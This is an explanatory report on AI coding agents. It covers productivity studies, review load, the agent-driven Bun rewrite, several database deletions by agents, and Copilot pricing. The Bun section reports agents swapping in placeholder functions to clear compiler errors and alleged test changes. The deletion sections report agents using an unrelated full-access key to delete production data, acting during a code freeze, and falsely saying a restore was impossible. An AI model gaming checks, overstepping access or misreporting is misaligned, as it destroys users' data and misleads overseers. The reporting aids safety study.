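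Stricter methods gave smaller estimates. The analysis above compared adopters with colleagues, some of whom had adopted AI earlier and were still getting faster, which can distort the results. He and colleagues therefore tried two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't started yet. The average gain over all the months after adoption was 14% with one and 18% with the other, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The equivalent figure was 42% in their basic model and 22% with controls for each month. They argue that the stricter methods understate the gain, because output rose across the whole company in early 2026 and in these methods that rise is counted as an effect of the date rather than of AI. Their argument is plausible, but the evidence for some gain is much better than the evidence for a gain of 46%.

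Developers who knew that management was counting pull requests don't appear to have split their work into smaller ones to raise the count. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Some of the extra lines may just be wordier code rather than more useful work, though, since the number of files in each pull request stayed the same. Developers also worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

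Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, the pattern fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down on large, established projects. If the shop's code is old enough to have a forgotten script that builds the sales report, the owners can probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

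The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore rose from roughly $1.60 to $19. If the additional spending produced all the additional pull requests, each of those cost about $45 in tokens. This is still cheap compared with a programmer's pay, but it excludes spending on Cursor and the time people spent reviewing the work.

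### Who reviewed the extra code

By April 2026, the company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. Bots did most of the additional reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
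| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

People probably reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

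Careful review also remained slow. Pull requests the company had labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish, but this figure later fell. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rush. The company had sped up by sending a smaller share of changes through careful review. Near the end of the period, it also began letting some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval.

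AI review may not be an equal substitute for human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that programmers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than AI reviewers' suggestions. Adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did. Adoption is only a rough guide to quality, since a busy programmer may ignore a correct warning from an AI reviewer.

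Other companies seem to have the same problem. Faros AI, which sells software for analyzing developers' work and so has a commercial interest in companies worrying about such problems, compared its customers' periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. In public projects, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work was increasingly likely to get a human review.

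### Reverts and later fixes

He and colleagues found no sign that developers had to undo or repair more changes, as they probably would have if weaker review had let many more faults through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality stayed the same.

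These measures would miss many faults. The shop might not notice that its sales report was broken until after the two-week window had closed. The fix also wouldn't count if a colleague made it or if the report's code was in another repository. An undiscovered security flaw would look the same as sound code, because nobody would have fixed it. And if a developer repairs a fault while building the next feature, there is no revert or separate fix to count.

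The number of reverts can also grow while their share stays flat. By April 2026 reverts per developer were about 1.4 times their earlier level, after adjustment for differences between developers. Bug fixes had grown to 2.6 times their earlier level and new features to 2.1 times. Developers may have used AI to work through a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing faults that AI had introduced. The researchers didn't have the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell which.

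### Weeks of heavy use at Microsoft

In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. They compared each engineer's weeks of light, moderate and heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks without it, adjusting for time spent in coding programs and web browsers. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use than in weeks without Copilot, 39% more with moderate use and 41% more with heavy use.

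Team deadlines seem to explain little of the link between engineers' Copilot use and their output. If a deadline were driving both, one engineer's Copilot use should also predict teammates' output, but the increase there was only 1% to 2%. Heilman and colleagues also checked whether engineers were just keener on AI in their productive weeks. They found that use of Microsoft's AI assistant in programs such as Word and Excel had almost no relationship to completed pull requests. Engineers had not split their work into smaller pull requests either, since the largest increase, 70% in weeks of heavy use, was in pull requests that changed seven or more files.

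The kind of work an engineer does in a given week is harder to rule out as an explanation. Heilman and colleagues' measure of use includes the suggestions that Copilot offers. An engineer who spends a week hunting for an obscure bug may have the code open for 30 hours but type very little, so Copilot offers few suggestions and the engineer finishes no pull requests. A week of routine features would bring many suggestions and many finished pull requests. Copilot would then seem to cause a difference that came from the task. The researchers accept that easier tasks could explain part of their result.

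They also think they may have understated the gain, because comparing weeks with equal coding time leaves out any hours that Copilot saved. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and profits from Copilot. Their 41% is close to He and colleagues' 46%, but this agreement doesn't mean much, because the 41% compares different weeks for the same engineer and the 46% estimates a gain that built up over months. The Microsoft data also leave out Copilot's command-line tool, so they are less informative about agents that edit whole projects.

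### From code to releases

A merged pull request is not yet software that a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gain from AI tools at each stage between the two. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Microsoft's records of Copilot use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI undetected. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version that the project publishes for people to use. The last column adds together the effects of code completion, supervised agents and background agents.

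| Measure | Completion | Supervised agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

The 180% figure for commits is an average of individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as one who goes from 20 to 60. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. Total output therefore grew by less than the average suggests. Some of the increase may also come from developers adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software,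 made 23% more commits in the long run.

The 30% figure for releases is less certain than the others because few of the developers published releases. It also leaves out background agents, which can't publish releases. Among supervised agents, the increase was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code but close to zero for users of Copilot's agent and Codex. Different kinds of developers chose each tool, so the difference may have little to do with the tools themselves.

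Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as review and design decisions. If output at one stage grows to G times its old level and the amount of human work stays the same, output at the next stage grows to

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its old level. The researchers chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results for completion, which speeds up only the writing of code. Completion raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. Applied five times in a row, the formula then predicts increases of 54% for files, 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases, fairly close to the actual figures.

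The same formula implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%, because the human work at the later stages wouldn't change. With supervised agents, releases rose by 20%, above that limit, which fits the researchers' view that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. However, the model is very simplified and treats every stage as equally dependent on human work.

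The gain could also disappear for other reasons. Agents tend to write wordy code, so some of the increase in lines may never have represented more work. Release counts, on the other hand, can understate work. A project that publishes a new version every month can put twice as many improvements into each version without its release count rising. The company that He and colleagues studied also shows that a business can get more code past the review stage by having people review less of it. The researchers had no release records, so they couldn't check whether customers got more features as a result.

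App stores give some idea of what reaches users. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new releases also increased in Google's stores for Android apps and Chrome extensions. But in all three stores, each month's new releases got no more ratings or downloads in total during their first three months than before. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

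Demirer and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the additional apps didn't help people find ones that suited them better. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still grows by a third. Users also have limited time to discover new apps, so flat downloads don't prove that the apps are bad. And app stores don't include the software that companies write for their own use, such as the shop's sales report.

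If human work is the bottleneck, hiring more people to write code won't help much. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer suggests companies form smaller teams and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

### Chosen use and counted pull requests

In all three studies, people chose when and how much to use AI, which makes it hard to tell whether the gains come from practice or from better models. He and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking for jumps in output after new Claude models came out. As a check, they also looked for a jump in August 2025, when they counted no new release. They found an effect as large as those after actual releases, so they drew no conclusion about the models.

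Demirer and colleagues think better models explain most of the growth over time. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. But by then those people also had about nine months of practice. Comparing them with developers who started after that release would be more informative. If the newcomers gained as much straight away, a company could wait for better models without losing much. Otherwise, it would do better to start early.

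Usage logs also miss some AI use. In He and colleagues' study, 36 of the 113 developers with no logged AI use had opened at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-written. Counting these 36 as AI users raised the estimated gain slightly.

Counting pull requests gives the same weight to one that stops the shop from charging customers twice and one that adds an unwanted button. It also leaves out design work, advice to colleagues and decisions not to build something. Even if AI did raise the number of pull requests by 46%, the value of the work could have risen by much more or much less.

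A randomised rollout would solve the problem of self-selected use. Heilman and colleagues decided against taking Copilot away from randomly chosen engineers, because it would disrupt their work and drive them to other tools. But a company that plans to introduce a new agent anyway could choose by lottery which teams get it first. It could then compare the teams' releases, reported faults and review hours as well as their pull requests.

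## Case reports of rewrites and deletions

Case reports describe in detail the rare jobs that go extremely well or badly, which don't show up in an average over thousands of pull requests. Most come from someone who was involved and has a stake in the story, so their value depends partly on how much other people could check. In two of the best-documented cases, which happened within weeks of each other in spring 2026, agents translated a program of more than half a million lines into another programming language in 11 days, and an agent deleted a small company's customer database in nine seconds.

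### How agents translated Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust.

In Zig, programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves once the program has finished with it. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot, which made Bun use more and more memory. They also sometimes released the same piece twice, which could crash it. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

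Sumner isn't a neutral source. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he did much of the job with a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, one agent did a task, two others looked for faults in the result, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising them.

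Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Other agents went through every data structure to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, because the Rust compiler requires that information. Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

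The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the project, and some ran commands that set aside or threw away uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies. The agents then wrote up to 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked yet.

The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became the next list of tasks. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders, which compile but don't do what the functions are supposed to do. Some also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and a few hours later both practices had stopped.

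Once Bun could start, the agents worked through the failing tests. Some tests were so demanding that they crashed the machine several times. Sumner writes that asking the agents was not enough to prevent this, so he had the operating system limit how much memory and processing power each test could use. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. He merged the translation on May 14, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

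### Why the translation was checkable

The change added about a million lines, far too many for one person to review closely in 11 days. Sumner read much of the code alongside the Zig original. For the rest, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and following the guide. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions and had them redo the work.

Bun's tests made this approach possible. They make 1.39 million checks on one version of Linux. They are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and run on Bun itself, so the same tests work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. If the tests had been in Zig, agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in a test and in the code it was meant to check.

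The agents also had a working original. Sumner asked for a translation that followed the Zig code closely, so a reviewer could compare the two versions of a function and treat almost any difference in behavior as a fault. Most programming jobs have no such reference, but the shop's rename does, because every page and report should work exactly as before.

A reviewing agent saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a data connection to a library that would close it a moment later. Rust automatically freed the connection's memory before then, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the bug.

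Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, since changing a test is different from deleting it, and some changes may have been legitimate. One old test expected Bun to return an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version failed that test because it needed less memory and could read the whole file. Settling the dispute would require reading the changed tests one by one.

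### Cost, delays and later faults

Before the merge, the agents used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output tokens. Sumner puts the price at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public rates, or 31 cents per line of the original code. The agents used about 113 input tokens for each output token, and 92% of the input came from the cache.

Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that many open-source maintainers can't afford $15,000 a day, and that the figure doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests. The figure also excludes Sumner's own time and everything the agents did after the merge. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the rewrite. But he says Bun would never have paid for that, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one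 at a time.

The 11 days cover only the work up to the merge. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release in Rust more than three months later.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the start | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| May 3 | 0 | Sumner starts the translation |
| May 14 | 11 | He merges it |
| June 17 | 45 | Claude Code starts using it |
| August 20 | 109 | First stable release |

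Users became impatient in the meantime. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists release dates that Bun's team announced and missed, starting with July 7. Lockwood found that the number of open pull requests from the project's bot account grew from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The translation probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because the release also added many features and fixed more than 2,900 issues. Still, a company planning a similar job should expect the wait between merge and release to last much longer than the translation.

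Some people used the Rust version for real work before August. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his computer in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code already ran on it. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' applications on Bun, had run into memory leaks and dropped database connections with the old version. It reports that the Rust version passed the same tests.

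By July 8 Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig both added a file to a list and checked the result. Rust leaves the matching check out of release builds, and the step that added the file was left out with it. As a result, the feature worked on the programmers' machines but broke for some users.

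In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. That cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects have. The reviewing agents and more than a million checks had missed both faults.

It's hard to tell how many more bugs the translation caused. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) fixed 202 issues in September and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) fixed another 166 in October, but those totals don't separate bugs caused by the translation from older bugs and feature requests.

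Sumner also counts 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version but were gone from the Rust version by July. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Programmers can still bypass some of the compiler's memory checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which held about 4% of the Rust code.

Rewriting Bun in Rust might have been the wrong solution even if the translation was accurate. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues that Bun's main problem was the quality of its code. Kelley created Zig, so he has reasons to defend it, but Sumner doesn't blame Zig either. A thorough cleanup in Zig might have removed many of the same bugs. Sumner had planned one, but he expected it to make the code clumsier without providing Rust's guarantees.

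### A compiler written from scratch

Lockwood mentions two earlier showcase projects, a web browser built by Cursor's agents and a C compiler built by Anthropic's. The compiler is a useful comparison because it was not a translation. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, reported in February 2026 that sixteen agents had written about 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000, and that the result could compile the Linux operating system.

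This job also had an established compiler, GCC, to compare against. When all the agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler handle the rest, so that each agent could track down a different fault.

The new compiler still needed GCC for a small part of Linux that runs when an ordinary PC starts up. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's speed optimizations switched off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, which suggests the agents were close to the largest project they could manage.

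### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, gave a detailed account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when he did not yet know whether he would get the data back. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The two accounts agree on the central event but disagree about some of its causes.

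On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where changes are tested before they reach the production system that customers use. The agent found that two sets of login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a disk in Railway's cloud, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do that, the agent needed an access key. (Programmers call this an API token, which is unrelated to the tokens that models read and write.) It searched the files it could reach and found a key in one unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web addresses for his services, but it also gave full control of everything in his Railway account.

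The agent then sent Railway a single request with the ID of the volume to delete. Railway's system accepted the key and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume contained the production database, and its backups also disappeared from view.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a backup that was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails.

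### What each party contributed

The accident started when the agent chose to go beyond a routine task, use a key that nobody had given it for that purpose, and delete a disk without finding out what was on it. A careful programmer would have stopped to ask about the mismatch.

Cursor supplied the harness that let the request through. Crane quotes its documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. The agent also had a written rule against destructive commands in git, the program that stores a project's history, unless the user asked for them. But the deletion was a request to a website, so the wording of that rule didn't cover it. A harness that blocked unfamiliar outgoing requests would have stopped it however the model interpreted its instructions. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it's hard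 to tell whether the problem was a fault in the product or his choice of settings.

Railway's part is clearer because the company admits most of it. If a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but if a program sent the same request through the older route that the agent used, the deletion took effect at once.

Crane writes that every Railway key has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower kinds existed, but concedes that the page for creating keys didn't make the right choice obvious. They may be talking about different limits. Crane wanted a key that could only change web addresses. Most of Railway's options limit a key to part of an account, such as one project, and only the kind designed for outside applications has detailed permissions. A key limited to PocketOS's production project might therefore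 still have let the agent delete that project's database.

PocketOS left a powerful key in a file that the agent could read, and its most recent backup outside the volume was three months old. Crane says Railway did not warn him about the key's powers and mentioned only in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes that volume's backups. The complaint is fair, but a company can test its backups by trying to restore one.

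The accident probably happened only because the agent made a mistake, the harness didn't block its request, the key allowed the deletion, and the deletion took effect immediately. Changing any of the last three would have limited the disruption at PocketOS to a few minutes. A recent backup stored elsewhere wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but it would have shortened the disruption.

### What PocketOS got back

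PocketOS seems to have recovered everything, and Abdelwahab says it is running again with all its data. Railway keeps a separate set of disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete and reproduces Crane's April 27 message confirming that Railway had the data.

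OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences, although the data was recovered. Its summary is labeled "AI generated" and dates from the day of the recovery, so it probably relies on Crane's first account. A researcher who used such entries to count permanent losses would wrongly include this one.

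Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that users could now undo a deletion for 48 hours, however they had made it, and gave the incident as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups and will reconsider how it presents the different keys. By the time of the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, either disputing Crane's account or announcing a change in response.

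The fast deletion route was also dangerous for people. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, a customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. The customer sent the same kind of deletion request, chose the wrong volume and lost production data.

### Replit and later deletions

The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody should change anything, but the agent deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin posted the agent's messages on X as events unfolded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

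Replit's agent was already connected to the production database, so unlike the agent at PocketOS, it didn't need to find a key. Masad responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but the key gave its agent access to production. Separation therefore works only if the agent also has no credentials for production.

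Replit (2025) announced in October that it would keep deleted databases for seven days, a safeguard similar to the one Railway extended after the PocketOS deletion. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions several cases, including a deletion during a code freeze, and argues that such accidents are failures of the tools rather than of the agents. He wrote this on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools, so he has a commercial reason to hold that view. The PocketOS case only partly supports him. Better tools would have limited the damage, but the agent still took a drastic step that nobody had requested.

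Customers have also reported losing data to Railway's own agent. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* (johanstivenrengifo), a customer asked the agent to analyze a connection error and says it replaced the database with a new one and deleted a disk holding about 400 megabytes of backups. *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026) describes a similar event in May, when the agent attached an empty volume in place of one with 433 mebibytes of data during an attempt to recover from an earlier outage. The customer asked Railway whether the original volume still existed, so the agent may have disconnected it without deleting it.

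Each account comes from a single customer, and neither has been independently confirmed. They matter because Abdelwahab recommends Railway's agent as safer on the grounds that it holds destructive changes for the user to review. If the two accounts are accurate, the review step may have been added later or missed these changes, or the users may have approved them without noticing what they would do.

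A delay on deletions doesn't prevent every kind of data loss. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a customer asked an agent to install an extra program next to a production application. The agent created a new database for the program but entered the production database's address in the program's settings. According to the customer, the program overwrote the production data. The customer's cheaper plan didn't include backups, and Railway's support bot answered that the company doesn't restore data after actions like this. The shop's owners would face the same problem if an agent wrote wrong addresses into their customer records, since the database would still exist but its contents would be wrong.

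### What an agent's confession is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it had been given. Crane presents this reply as an admission on the record, and his title says that the agent "confessed in writing".

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details because some of them come from the chatbot itself. One commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in the discussion *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, objects that asking an agent why it did something shows a misunderstanding.

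The objection is mostly right. A model answers a question about its motives like any other, by generating text that fits the prompt. Here the prompt would have contained the project's rules, a record of the deletion and a question from an upset user. A list of broken rules with an apology fits that prompt well, whatever led to the deletion. If Crane had given the same record to another model and asked it to explain "its" behavior, that model might have written a very similar confession to something it hadn't done.

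An explanation can still point to facts people can check. Crane could check whether the quoted rule was in the agent's instructions, and he says it matched both Cursor's published wording and his own project's rules. He could also check whether the volume served both staging and production. But he has no similar way to check the agent's statement that it "guessed". Reasoning the agent wrote down before the deletion would be better evidence than an explanation it wrote afterwards, though that reasoning can also leave out what actually influenced the action.

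Agents can also be wrong about plain facts in these conversations. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway, and the restore worked. Someone who believed the agent's account of its feelings might also have believed that the data was lost and given up on it.

A better way to find the cause would be to recreate the situation with fake data and run the agent many times. Suppose the agent deleted the volume in 30 of 100 runs, but in only three of 100 when its instructions also banned deletions through web requests. The narrow wording of the original rule would then look like an important cause. If the agent still deleted the volume in 30 runs, a clearer rule probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

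### From single cases to rates

Agents can also exceed their instructions without deleting anything. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model working on a long task had posted publicly on GitHub against its instructions. In September the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

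A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible and show how it happened. The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 showed that an agent working on a test copy of a website can affect the real one if it can reach a powerful key, which the shop's owners might not have expected. They can search their own computers for such keys without knowing how often these accidents happen.

Deciding whether an agent's help is worth the remaining risk requires knowing how often agents delete data, and case reports can't show that. Suppose 20 deletions became public in a year. If agents had done half a million jobs where they could reach production data, that would be one reported deletion per 25,000 jobs, and if they had done ten million, one per 500,000. Nobody seems to publish the number of such jobs. The number of deletions is uncertain too, because a company that restores its data within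 an hour has little reason to tell anyone, while a deletion that takes nine seconds and is followed by a written confession gets worldwide attention.

Success stories have the same problem. Sumner didn't expect the translation to work when he began, and had planned to spend only a week testing the idea. If he had given up, he might never have written about it, and other teams may have tried something similar and given up without reporting it. The Bun case shows that agents can translate a very large program when they have thorough tests and a working original, but it doesn't show how likely the next team is to succeed. To measure the rate of successes or deletions, researchers have to repeat the same task many times. For example, they could leave a fake access key where an agent will find it and count how often the agent uses it, with and without safeguards such as permission prompts and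 sandboxes.

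## Price lists and the incentives they create

Vendors' price lists and billing rules are the best evidence of what an agent's work costs, because they determine what customers pay. They are weaker evidence of why a vendor charges that way, and they go out of date quickly. GitHub changed how it charges for Copilot's agents three times between June 2025 and June 2026, so the shop's owners could have been billed very different amounts for the same rename depending on when they ordered it.

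### Who pays for long and failed sessions

A vendor can charge a flat fee with usage limits, or charge per request, per token or credit, or per completed task. Each scheme splits the cost of computing differently between buyer and seller.

| Scheme | Who pays for a long session | Who pays for a failed session |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee with limits | The seller, until the user reaches the limit | The seller, though the attempt uses up part of the user's allowance |
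| Fee per request | The seller | The seller pays for the computing, and the user pays another fee to try again |
| Fee per token or credit | The user | The user |
| Fee per completed task | The seller | The seller |

At current Claude Opus 5.5 rates, the 100-turn session in the first section's example costs $4.43, with $3.43 for input, assuming a perfect cache, and $1 for output. A user who pays by the token owes that amount whether or not the rename works, and another $4.43 for a second try. Under a rule that GitHub introduced in July 2025 (GitHub, 2025), a session with its coding agent used exactly one request, regardless of how many files it changed or how complex the task was. An extra request cost 4 cents. The user paid separately for the agent's time on GitHub's servers.

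A fee per completed task looks best for the buyer, but both sides would have to agree on what "completed" means. If it means the tests pass, the shop pays in full even for a rename that breaks the sales report. If it means the shop merges the change, a dishonest customer could copy the code, reject the pull request and pay nothing. The seller would also have to charge enough for successful tasks to cover the cost of failed ones, so customers with easy tasks would subsidize those with hard ones.

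### How GitHub Copilot moved to metered pricing

Stropek's *Price hike for AI coding tools* describes how Copilot long offered unlimited completions and chat for $10 a month. In June 2025 GitHub began to count "premium requests", which covered the stronger models and the agents. The $10 Pro plan included 300 a month and the $39 Pro+ plan 1,500. GitHub counted only the prompts users typed, so the agent's own tool calls were free. Some models used up several requests per prompt. Users who ran out could buy more or continue with one of the cheaper models included in the plan.

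When GitHub cut the price of an agent session to one request that July, it told customers they could delegate up to 20 times as many tasks for the same money. The new price gave users a good reason to put as much work as possible into each prompt.

In April 2026 GitHub paused new sign-ups for its individual plans, tightened its token limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from Pro. It said that a handful of requests now commonly cost the company more than the customer's monthly fee. About a week later it announced the end of premium requests for most customers.

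GitHub gave three main reasons for the change: agents used far more computing than the chat assistant the scheme was built for, the company had absorbed much of the rising cost, and metering would reduce the need to restrict heavy users. The announcement included no cost figures. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026) reports that, according to internal documents, the cost of serving Copilot customers had nearly doubled since January. That supports GitHub's explanation, but it doesn't show how much profit the new prices include.

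Customers who had paid for a year in advance could keep the old scheme until their plan ran out, but on much worse terms. GitHub raised the charge for each prompt to 27 requests for recent Opus models and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A Pro subscriber's 300 monthly requests therefore cover 11 prompts to Opus 4.8 or five to GPT-5.5. At 4 cents per request, an extra GPT-5.5 prompt costs $2.28, which is cheap for a session of several hours but very expensive for a quick question.

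### Credits in each plan

GitHub (2026) confirmed that metered billing began on June 1 for all Copilot plans. Each plan now includes a monthly allowance of AI credits worth one cent each.

| Plan | Monthly price | Included credits | Value of credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 1,500 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | 7,000 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | 20,000 | $200 |
| Business | $19 per user | 1,900 per user | $19 |
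| Enterprise | $39 per user | 3,900 per user | $39 |

GitHub announced in April that Pro subscribers would get $10 of credits. Customers asked whether the allowance would last, so before the launch GitHub added a second part to it, called the flex allotment, which is why press reports after the launch, such as Jacobs, *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*, give $15. In September, GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* still listed the Pro allowance as 1,000 base credits and 500 flex credits.

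The base part always matches the subscription price, but GitHub can change the flex part as models and their prices change, so a Pro subscriber can count on only $10 of the $15. Unused credits expire at the end of the month, so someone who uses all 1,500 pays two-thirds of a cent per credit, while someone who uses 500 pays two cents, twice the list price.

Users within a business share a pool of credits, so credits that one user leaves unused can cover another's heavier use. From June through August, existing business customers received larger allowances of 3,000 credits per user on the Business plan and 7,000 on Enterprise. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes* describes these amounts as a bonus, but GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* lists them as total allowances. When the promotion ended on August 31, the allowance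 fell by 37% on Business and 44% on Enterprise.

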